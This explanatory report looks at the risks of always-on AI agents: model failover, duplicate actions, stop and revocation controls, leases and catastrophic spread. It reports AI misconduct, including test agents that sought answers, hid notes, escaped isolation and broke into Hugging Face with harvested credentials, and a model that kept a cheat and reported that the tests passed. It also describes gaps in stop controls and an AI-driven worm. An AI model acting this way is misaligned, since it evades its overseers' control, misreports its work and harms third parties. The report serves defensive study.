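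Each Enactor checks only once, before it starts, that its plan is newer than the last one applied. That night one Enactor ran into unusual delays and kept retrying, while a second Enactor applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones. The slow Enactor, whose check had passed long before, then overwrote the newer plan with its old one. The second Enactor's cleanup deleted that old plan, which was now active, and every address for DynamoDB in the region disappeared. People had to repair the resulting state because the automation couldn't.

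AWS restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., but the disruption lasted until 2:20 p.m., about 14 and a half hours in all. That morning, a second automated system, automatic failover, added to the disruption. It tests machines and takes faulty ones out of service, but it began removing healthy ones because their network settings hadn't arrived yet. Engineers switched it off at 9:36 a.m., which brought the healthy machines back. AWS disabled the DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the fault, and is adding a limit on how much capacity automatic failover can remove.

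The old plan resembles a stored approval because the Enactor relied on a check that was correct when made but out of date by the time it acted. Checking again just before each change would probably have prevented the outage, as would having the DNS service refuse any plan older than the current one. More supervision would have helped less, because the harmful step was over almost at once. AWS's limit on removals is also useful because it doesn't require the automation to be right. An agent that restarts or isolates servers could have a similar limit.

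Even a system designed to fail open may not do so when it should. AWS had built its support site to bypass an account-checking program if that program didn't respond. During the outage the program responded incorrectly, so the site didn't bypass it and locked out legitimate customers. Designers usually plan for a check that doesn't respond, but incorrect responses can be harder to notice.

### When another model takes over

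Agents can also fail over from one model to another. If a provider is down, routing software can send the same conversation to a different model, often from another company. The new model gets the same task and the same tool permissions, but the owner may have tested only the original.

The owner may not know about the switch. *Testing Conversation Preservation Across LLM APIs* (2026) examined gateways, programs that pass requests between applications and model providers, and found one that rerouted requests to another provider after errors and reported ordinary success. That gateway also forwarded authentication headers, which can contain credentials, to the second provider. A different program turned off Gemini's safety filters without logging the change. By 15 October, maintainers had fixed seven of the 26 problems that the researchers reported publicly.

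A system can also switch models when nothing has failed. In *Permission Denied* (2026), a test of coding agents, Anthropic's systems sometimes sent requests for Claude Fable 5 to Claude Opus 4.8 instead, as a safety measure. This affected 27.6% of 801 trials, and in just over half of those, both models did part of the work. The researchers knew because their own gateway recorded which model served each request. Any agent's owner could take the same precaution.

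Models given the same permissions can differ widely in how well they resist attacks. In the approval experiment, 35% of attacks eventually succeeded against Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and none against Claude Sonnet 5. If a router normally used Claude Sonnet 5 and switched to the Gemini model as a backup 0.5% of the time, attacks spread evenly over the year would succeed only about 0.2% of the time. But providers announce outages on public status pages, so an attacker could wait for one and then send the email.

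That comparison assumes a model behaves the same way in a conversation it has taken over as in its own, but the best evidence suggests it often doesn't. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), a weaker model first did something wrong, such as cheating on a coding test or writing a false record. The researchers then handed the session to a stronger model, which was supposed to check the work, repair it and report honestly. The misconduct often survived, and in many cases the stronger model recognised the cheat and called it wrong but kept it.

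Neither of two leading models was consistently better. In one task, Claude Opus 5.5 kept the suspect line of code and reported that all tests passed, while GPT-6 Astra deleted the line and left the faulty test failing. When the earlier model had changed the test itself, Astra kept the change and Opus reversed it. In a small follow-up, showing the new model exactly what the earlier one had changed had mixed results.

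This study starts with misconduct, so it can't show how often an ordinary failover makes an agent unsafe. A new model may also lose track of the owner's rules. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tested switches between nine models at the last turn of a conversation. Where the test scored instructions built up over several turns, switching mainly disturbed how well the new model followed those instructions. Results depended on the pair of models and the direction of the switch, and a pair that worked badly in one direction could work well in the other. An owner who tests a switch from model A to model B therefore still has to test the switch back.

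Switching back after a failover may be harder than the failover itself. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026) reports 58,000 runs of coding agents, most with a change of model partway through. The study measured quality and cost, not safety. In one pair of Claude models, the weaker solved 54.6% of tasks alone and the stronger 75.8%. When the weaker model took over from the stronger, they solved 65.6%. On the tasks used for the opposite switch, the stronger model solved 79.2% alone but 69.2% after inheriting the weaker model's full record, including its false starts.

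When a main model comes back after an outage and takes over work its backup has begun, it is in much the same position. Ganz and colleagues found that the stronger model did better if it received the edited files without the earlier conversation. With a pair of GPT models, this raised the rate from 67.5% to 79.7%. Discarding the conversation might also remove some inherited misconduct, but it would discard any limits the owner had stated there, which is another reason to keep limits in the permissions themselves.

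None of these studies combined a provider outage, live permissions and an attack, so the size of the risk is unknown. In the meantime, an owner can name the backup models in advance, test each with the agent's real permissions, and restrict any other model to read-only access. Zhang and Zhang's proposal to suspend grants when an agent changes would have much the same effect.

### Actions that happen twice

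Suppose an agent asks a bank to pay a supplier $400, and the bank does, but the connection breaks before the confirmation arrives. The agent can't tell whether the payment failed or only the reply did. If it tries again, the supplier may get $800.

The standard way to prevent duplicate actions is an idempotency key, a unique label for each intended action. For payments, the bank records each label, and if a request arrives with an old one, it returns the original result and doesn't pay again. This works well for ordinary programs, which repeat the same request. A language model might instead write a new request for the same payment, which gets a new label, and a backup model might have no record of the first attempt. So the software around the model should create the label when the agent first decides to pay, and store it where every backup can find it. Many services don't offer such labels.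 With ordinary email, for example, the agent has to check the sent folder before it tries again.

A gateway can cause the opposite error. *Testing Conversation Preservation Across LLM APIs* also found that the gateway marked some replies as complete, and charged for them, even though they had broken off midway. An agent could then record a job as finished when the model had given only part of its instructions.

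Retries can prevent the backup from working at all. *ContinuityBench* (2026) tests whether a conversation's history survives a switch between providers. During its development, researchers ran up to 100 conversations at once and tried a backup service that accepted only 15 requests a minute. The refused requests set off a storm of retries. A company with hundreds of agents on one provider could overload its backup provider in the same way within seconds.

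Delayed actions need a time limit after which they expire. During GitHub's recovery, the system discarded about 200,000 queued notifications that had waited too long, and engineers extended the limit to save the rest. That was the right choice because customers still wanted the notifications. A short limit is usually safer for an agent's actions, because the reason for them may no longer apply.

### Two copies that both think they are in charge

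If a backup starts because it can't reach the main agent, the main agent may still be running, a problem engineers call split brain. Both copies of a mailbox watcher would then answer the same customer, perhaps with different promises. If each copy keeps its own count, the two can send 120 messages under a cap of 60. Some mail services also treat the reuse of an old refresh token as a sign of theft, so two copies that share one could lock each other out.

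One defence is a majority vote, since two groups can't both contain more than half of the members. GitHub's Orchestrator used one, which settled which copy of Orchestrator was in charge but couldn't recover changes that the old databases had accepted and not passed on. Another defence is a lease, a right to act that expires unless the holder renews it. A copy that loses contact has to stop when its lease runs out, and the backup waits until then to start.

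A slow copy may still finish an action after its lease has expired, as the slow Enactor did when it applied its old plan. The service that receives the commands can guard against this by giving each new lease holder a higher number and refusing commands with a lower one. This works even if the slow copy doesn't know that another copy has replaced it.

Leases can fail on a large scale too. AWS uses them to manage the physical servers behind its rented machines, and many ran out while DynamoDB was down. When DynamoDB recovered, so many servers needed new leases that the attempts timed out, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. Engineers had no established procedure for this. They eventually limited incoming work and restarted some of the computers that manage the servers. All the leases were renewed by 5:28 a.m., three hours after DynamoDB's addresses were back.

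Backups also complicate stopping an agent on purpose. Monitoring software may treat a stopped agent as a crashed one and start its replacement. The order to stop therefore has to be stored somewhere every copy checks before acting, and a copy that can't check for it should stop.

### Which permissions should survive?

*AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by a language model, divides permissions by the purpose of the action. If the program that authorizes actions crashes, the robot is not allowed to continue its mission, but it can still use a small set of emergency actions that its operators approved beforehand, such as stopping, releasing dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position or asking a person for help.

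The same approach suits these agents if the emergency set is small and has been tested. The choice for each permission depends on whether waiting would do more harm than a wrong action, and whether anyone could undo the mistake. Read-only access is often a good compromise if there is a cap on how much the agent can read. The table gives reasonable defaults, but a hospital or a bank might choose differently.

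| Permission | When its check is unavailable | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Stop, pause or call a person | Fail open | Waiting is dangerous, and a false alarm costs little |
| Watch servers and send alarms to one fixed address | Fail open | The owner needs alarms most during an outage, and a fixed address limits leaks |
| Restart one server that separate monitoring shows is down | Fail open, at most twice | Delay is expensive, and the limit contains a mistake |
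| Exceed a quota on routine, harmless requests | Fail open, up to a fixed local cap | Refusing everyone does more harm than some overuse, but a looping agent still needs a limit |
| Read and sort the owner's mail | Drop to read-only, with a cap on messages | The agent can still spot urgent mail, and sorting can wait |
| Edit shared files or change server settings | Drop to read-only and queue the changes | The agent can prepare a repair for someone to check later |
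| Write to strangers, pay, delete or export records in bulk | Fail closed | Few of these mistakes are reversible |
| Create credentials, widen permissions or turn off logging | Fail closed | A brief gap in checking could become lasting access |
| Any change by a backup model that the owner hasn't tested | Drop to read-only | Models with the same permissions can behave very differently |
| Any change by a copy that can't confirm it is in charge | Drop to read-only | Another copy may already be doing the work |

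## Could an always-on agent do catastrophic damage before it is stopped?

Most of the harm described so far stayed within one company or among its customers. A catastrophe here means large harm that is hard to reverse and reaches well beyond one organisation. If a single action causes all of the harm, how quickly people stop the agent afterwards makes no difference. Otherwise, the harm becomes catastrophic only if it grows or spreads faster than people can notice and stop it.

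The earlier calculation added a fixed amount of damage for each hour, but harm that spreads can multiply. Suppose a fault starts in one system and the number of affected systems doubles every hour. After 14 hours, the average delay for an owner who monitors an agent only during working hours, it would affect 16,384 systems. If the number doubled once a day instead, it would reach only about 1.5 in the same time. A long unattended period is therefore most dangerous when the harm can double many times before the period ends.

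The damage also depends on how many systems the fault can reach. If the agent's permissions cover only 40 systems and the fault can't spread beyond them, it can affect at most 40. The breadth of the permissions limits the possible damage, and the time taken to stop the agent determines how much of it occurs.

### Why ending the program may not be enough

An owner can cancel an agent's task, end its program and revoke its token, and the agent's work can still continue. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, show how with an example of a worker program that runs on a remote server and acts for two people. Call them Ana and Ben, and suppose the job is a $400 payment:

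1. With Ana's permission, her agent reserves the payment with a provider and puts a message about it in a queue that the worker reads.
2. Ana cancels the task, and the service replies that the cancellation succeeded.
3. She revokes the token that the agent started with.
4. She checks that the agent's program has ended on her machine.
5. The worker reads the message and completes the payment.

Everything Ana saw was accurate, but each sign covered only part of the system:

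| What the owner sees | What it establishes | What could still act |
|---|---|---|
| The service acknowledges the cancellation | It accepted the request or tried to carry it out | Work already under way, or handed to other agents |
| The program has ended | One program on one machine has stopped | Queued jobs, timers and credentials elsewhere |
| The issuer has revoked the token | The issuer no longer accepts that token | Credentials derived from it, and operations that a service has already accepted |
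| One provider reports nothing outstanding | That provider has no open work | A message on its way between two providers |

Deleting the worker would stop Ana's payment, but it would also stop Ben's jobs. Keeping it could let Ana's job continue using Ben's permission. Zhu and Wang would let a job continue only if Ben's current permission covers it without Ana's, and only after the system has formally switched the job to his permission.

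The method starts with a "cut", an entry in a central record that retires Ana's permission so that nobody can issue new credentials under it. Each service that carries out actions then puts up a "fence" and refuses anything that still depends on the retired permission. Each service also has to account for any actions that got through between the cut and the fence. The system checks what happened to every message between services, then reports that the permission can no longer cause anything new, that something is still live, or that the result is unknown, and it never treats a timeout as success.

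Zhu and Wang tested a small implementation on 17 cases, and all 17 gave the results they had specified in advance. In the most useful cases, an action was already scheduled when the owner tried to stop it. The action still ran in both cases with only a cancellation and in the one case with a cut but no fence. The system refused the action in both cases with a cut and a fence. It also refused in one case after a restart, and in another where an old copy of the program had loaded its records before the cut.

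This shows that the fence makes the difference, but it doesn't show that the method works on real services, because the test used no outside provider and replaced actions with harmless records. The safety guarantee also depends on nine assumptions. The most demanding are that the owner has a complete list of the services and channels involved, that every protected action passes a checkpoint able to refuse it, and that each service accurately reports what it has accepted. The guarantee doesn't cover an agent that finds an unlisted route, and a fence can't undo a payment that has already gone through.

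The stop controls in current agent software are often unreliable. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) examined the pause, cancel and timeout controls in six frameworks, the libraries that developers use to build agents, and found that none reliably prevented further actions after a stop. Five of the frameworks can ask a person to approve an action before it runs, but in all five, another action that the agent started in parallel could take effect while the person was still deciding. Some cancelled actions also took effect after the framework had reported the cancellation.

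With live models, actions got past a pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. On more natural customer-service tasks, the flaw didn't appear because the models made changes one at a time. Khan also built a separate gate that every action must pass through. It blocked every type of failure found in the tests and added about a millisecond to each change. But like Zhu and Wang's fence, it works only if the agent can't bypass it.

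Scheduled jobs are easy to overlook when stopping an agent. *After the Attacker Leaves* (2026) reports that Hermes Agent checks every 60 seconds for jobs that are due. A poisoned job can recur indefinitely without the main agent rereading it, so closing the conversation that created the job doesn't stop it.

An agent may also have started sub-agents, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that stopping the agent may require intervening on each one. It proposes that revoking a credential should cancel every credential derived from it. Agents can also spread a fault just by reading each other's work. In *Airlock*, Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026) tested this in a simulated home where a planning agent gave an assistant a corrupted device schedule. An alert came 15 seconds after the assistant began serving requests. By then, the bad schedule had affected 15 of 81 tasks and caused seven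 wrong lamp commands.

With no further intervention, 13 more wrong commands followed, the first 7.6 seconds after the alert. Blocking the bad schedule at that point prevented none of them, because the assistant had already read it. Stopping the whole team prevented all 13 but shut the assistant down. Blocking every device also worked but disabled a second agent that had never read the schedule. Zhan and colleagues instead recorded which agent had read what, blocked all the wrong lamp commands and kept the unaffected agent running. They assume the agents don't try to evade the system, so the result applies to accidents more than to an agent that resists being stopped.

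### How far expiry limits the damage

If a service can't recall a token, the token works until it expires. Someone who steals a one-hour token at a random moment can use it for 30 minutes on average and an hour at most. If the issuer can revoke it, the thief's time is the shorter of two periods:

thief's time = the shorter of (time until expiry) and (time to notice the theft + time for revocation to take effect)

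The thief who used Drift's tokens had access for at least ten days. If the tokens had expired after one hour, that time would have been cut by over 99%, unless the thief also had a refresh token.

Token expiry would not have stopped the deletion at PocketOS, which took nine seconds, because a token that expired that quickly would be useless for most ordinary work.

When harm multiplies, shortening a token's lifetime can reduce the harm more than proportionally. If a fault needs a valid token to spread and doubles every hour, it reaches 256 systems with an eight-hour token but only two with a one-hour token. This assumes that the fault can't pick up new credentials as it spreads, which often won't be true. The Drift thief, for example, searched the stolen records for such credentials.

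Expiry also doesn't cancel work that a service has already accepted. If a bank accepts a transfer at 2:59 and the agent's token expires at 3:00, the transfer still goes ahead.

### Permission that lapses unless a supervisor renews it

Leases, discussed earlier as a way to settle which copy of an agent is in charge, can also keep an agent under supervision. A supervising program outside the agent checks on it every few minutes and extends its permission a little each time. If the program stops renewing the permission, it lapses, even if the network connection is down. Revocation, by contrast, requires someone to notice a problem and get an order through to the agent.

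Suppose each lease lasts ten minutes and the supervisor renews it every two. If the supervisor decides to stop the agent, or crashes, the permission ends eight to ten minutes later. A crash can therefore stop an agent that is working properly. A supervisor with 99.9% uptime might have 20 outages a year, each lasting 26 minutes. On average, the agent would keep its permission for the first nine minutes of each outage and lose 17 minutes of working time, or nearly six hours over the year. Longer leases, like longer-lived credentials, would reduce this loss but let a runaway agent continue for longer.

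How much a lease protects depends on what the supervisor checks before renewing it. If the supervisor renews the lease whenever it is running, the lease protects only against the supervisor's own failure. If a person has to approve each renewal, the agent stops when that person goes to sleep. As a compromise, a program could renew the lease as long as the agent stays under its caps and no alarm has gone unanswered.

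One supervisor for a thousand agents can also stop them all by mistake, which would be dangerous if they were running hospital equipment or a power network. Those agents need a safe state to fall back to, or a second supervisor that doesn't share the first one's faults. Leases also depend on reliable clocks. Zhu and Wang accept an expired lease as evidence that permission has ended only if the lease also covers work the agent passed on to others.

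### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The best-measured case of automation acting faster than its operators could stop it didn't involve AI. On 1 August 2012, the US stockbroker Knight Capital lost control of a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the stock market. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out what the market's regulator, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), found.

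Knight had installed new code on seven of its eight servers, but a technician missed the last one. That server still had an old trading function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the code that counted completed trades and stopped the old function, and didn't test the function afterward. The new code reused a setting that had once switched the old function on. When orders with that setting reached the eighth server that morning, it kept sending new orders without checking how many it had already filled.

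In about 45 minutes, Knight's program responded to 212 customer orders with over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. Knight was left with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions ($3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it owed) and lost more than $460 million.

Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, a system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned the old function, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. After the market opened, senior staff could see a large position building up. They had no procedure for disconnecting the program, so they tried to find the fault while the program kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which made things worse by activating the old function there too.

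Having people present during business hours wasn't enough, because they had no quick, agreed way to stop the program. The account where the trades accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could block orders. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so automatically enforcing the limit would have stopped the program almost at once.

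The old function was also a kind of residual authority, because it could still send orders even though Knight hadn't needed it for nine years. A program started that morning with the same code and permissions would have done the same damage, so running all night played no part.

This was a disaster for Knight but not a catastrophe by the definition used here. The trades affected others, and 37 stocks moved by more than 10%, but Knight bore most of the loss. It agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, according to the SEC (2013).

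### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. People stopped the activity, but it started again. OpenAI says in its technical report that it was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet, with some safeguards off so the tests would show their full ability. Many of them looked for the answers elsewhere instead of solving the tasks as intended.

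In May, agents began leaving each other notes in an internal store of software packages that they could all access. In late June, they gained administrator control of the store. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced the activity to a test but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the store had crashed, OpenAI took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It then set up a new store, blocked the flaws it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July.

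By the next day, agents had found another way to exchange messages and reach the internet. They broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Zhan and colleagues report that roughly 1,200 agents used the new message board and about 700 joined the attack.

OpenAI had given many test runs the same credential for the package store, and agents used it to communicate. They also found Hugging Face users' credentials that were already exposed on the internet. Once inside Hugging Face's systems, they collected more powerful credentials and posted some of these on the message board, where other agents could use them.

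On 19 July, agents running a different model found key material left over from the earlier activity. They used it to create a new administrator credential and regained control of the package store. Revoking the old tokens couldn't prevent this, because anyone with the key could make new ones.

Hugging Face found the intrusion first, using AI models that look for suspicious patterns in its security records. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company says it closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials. It also used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. Commercial models refused to help because the records contained real attack commands, so the company used a model it could run itself.

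OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and the next day connected it with Hugging Face's disclosure. It then stopped the tests, cut off network access and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down everything running on the research model mainly responsible and on closely related models, but on 29 July it found and shut down one more version. Containment began on 20 July, 12 days after the agents first gained internet access on 8 July.

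The agents in this incident are hard to classify as either always-on or session-bounded. Hugging Face describes a swarm of short-lived sandboxes, the isolated environments in which agents run. When individual agents stopped, the messages, accounts and credentials they left behind let others continue. Limiting each session wouldn't have been enough unless OpenAI had also cleared what the agents left in shared storage.

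OpenAI found that agents allowed to work longer were more likely to look for ways out and join the message board. Impossible tasks seem to have contributed too. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. This fits the earlier experiment in which pressure to finish made agents break more rules.

The tests also differed from normal use. In a test after the incident, OpenAI found that models could be over 100 times less likely to attack its infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software of its commercial products.

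The harm spread beyond one company but was far from catastrophic. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and data sets it hosts, and verified that the software it publishes was clean. If the agents had altered any of these, the damage could have reached many more organisations.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But an early warning doesn't help if staff decide to let the activity continue, as they did after the alert in June. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. It is also working on a system that ends a test automatically if nobody responds.

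### Reasons to expect a large effect

Time can matter most when a fault passes from one agent to another. Epidemiologists ask how many people each infected person infects, because an outbreak grows if the number is above one and dies out if it is below. The same calculation works for agents:

agents affected by each affected agent = messages per hour × chance that a message passes on the fault × hours until someone stops or repairs the agent

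Suppose an affected agent sends ten messages an hour and each has a 2% chance of passing on the fault. If the agent's session ends after two hours and its memory is erased, it passes the fault to 0.4 others on average, and the outbreak dies out after reaching fewer than two agents in all. If the agent runs unattended for 14 hours, it passes the fault to 2.8 others on average, so the outbreak grows, and the fifth round of spread alone adds about 172 agents.

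These numbers are invented, but they show how running agents for more hours could raise catastrophic risk much more than proportionally. The permission to send messages matters just as much. If each agent could send only one message an hour, it would affect 0.28 others on average in 14 hours, and the outbreak would still die out.

Agents that share a model are especially exposed to this kind of spread, because a message that fools one will probably fool many of the others.

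An experiment with a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, gives some idea of how quickly an AI agent could spread. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm that used an AI model to plan its attacks and ran the model on machines it had taken over. On an isolated network of 33 machines with common security weaknesses, it copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines in seven days. An AI company couldn't have stopped it by closing an account, and removing any single machine from the network wouldn't have ended the spread.

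If that spread had been steady, the number of machines would have doubled about every 38 hours. A 14-hour delay in responding would have increased the total by about 30%, and a week's delay would have multiplied it by more than 20. The early spread may have been faster, since the worm had fewer new machines to reach as time went on. Guan and colleagues built the worm to attack, so its spread is not evidence of how often an ordinary agent would behave this way.

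Always-on agents also give patient attackers more time. An attacker who can make an agent leak 20 records an hour without setting off an alarm would get 10,000 records in a year if the agent runs for 500 hours, but about 175,000 if it never stops. The attacker can also wait for a holiday or an outage to use a broad permission. *The Law of Stop* (2026) warns that harm can build up through small steps that each look sensible, though it cites a study in which a simple monitor flagged most violations three or four steps before they happened.

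An agent with access to critical systems could harm many people with a single mistake. For example, one with lasting control over a power network could affect hospitals and water utilities that have no contract with its owner and no way to stop it.

Agents that help develop AI could pass on a fault to later models. OpenAI reports that the research model mainly responsible for the intrusion was being trained while agents could use the unintended message board. Its training had also sometimes rewarded agents for getting around the limits of their environment. Shutting down the agents that first got around those limits wouldn't have removed what the model had learned, and OpenAI later also stopped training and using models derived from it. An agent that worked continuously on training could affect several new models before anyone noticed, and each would then run with its own permissions.

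### Reasons to doubt it

Some severe damage takes little time. PocketOS lost its database in seconds, and Knight lost $460 million in less than an hour while its staff were at work. At Hugging Face, the agents went from one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. One session on a long task could last that long, so requiring agents to stop when the task ends might not have prevented this.

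Breadth of access may also matter more than hours. One agent that can change the software on millions of computers could cause a catastrophe in a single session, while a million agents that can only label their owners' mail are unlikely to cause one even if they run all year. Hours and messages count equally in the outbreak calculation, but an owner can often block all messages to strangers without losing much, whereas a mailbox watcher is useless if it never runs.

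Defenders can also run AI around the clock. Hugging Face's intruders worked over a weekend, and AI helped the company detect and analyse what they did. The company has since improved its alerts so that serious ones reach a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that some took longer before.

Automated defenses can also cut off an agent's access quickly. *Optional Traps* (2026) planted a false credential where attacking agents might find it and revoked the access of any agent that used it. In one test, the system caught three agents within a minute of offering them the false credential and refused their next 58 requests, while other agents kept their access. The system doesn't catch agents that never use the false credential, and in another test it also cut off a legitimate agent that had been given the right credential but tried the false one instead.

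*Law at the Speed of AI* relays a claim by the chip company NVIDIA that its monitoring system can isolate an agent within milliseconds of an attempt to leave its permitted area. That would be fast enough to stop a nine-second deletion, but only if the deletion counted as leaving that area. The deletion at PocketOS may not have, because the agent used a valid token.

A defender that can stop other agents also needs powerful standing permissions. An attacker who controls it could shut down healthy systems or leave a harmful agent running. The stop command needs protection too, because an agent may obey one without checking who sent it, as *The Law of Stop* notes. Someone could then disable a defender just by telling it to stop.

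No study has measured whether running agents continuously makes a catastrophe more likely. Experiments can measure how a fault spreads among test agents or how long it takes to stop them, but estimating the risk of catastrophe from those results requires assumptions about real permissions, defences and attackers.

Waiting for more experience won't settle the question soon either. When an event hasn't happened in a large number of independent trials, statisticians put the upper limit on its probability at about three divided by the number of trials, with 95% confidence. If a million agents ran for a year without a catastrophe, the limit would be three in a million per agent per year, which still allows a rate of up to three catastrophes a year across all of them. A larger fleet wouldn't help, because the limit per agent would fall only in proportion to the number of agents, leaving the total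 at three a year. The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, and agents that share a model aren't.

An owner can measure how long it takes to stop their own agent. They could give it harmless test jobs, including a queued task, a scheduled task and one passed to another agent, then order a stop without warning the staff on call. The real stopping time is the time from the order to the last completed action. If any job still runs the next day, the stop order failed to block it, and the owner needs a control that does.
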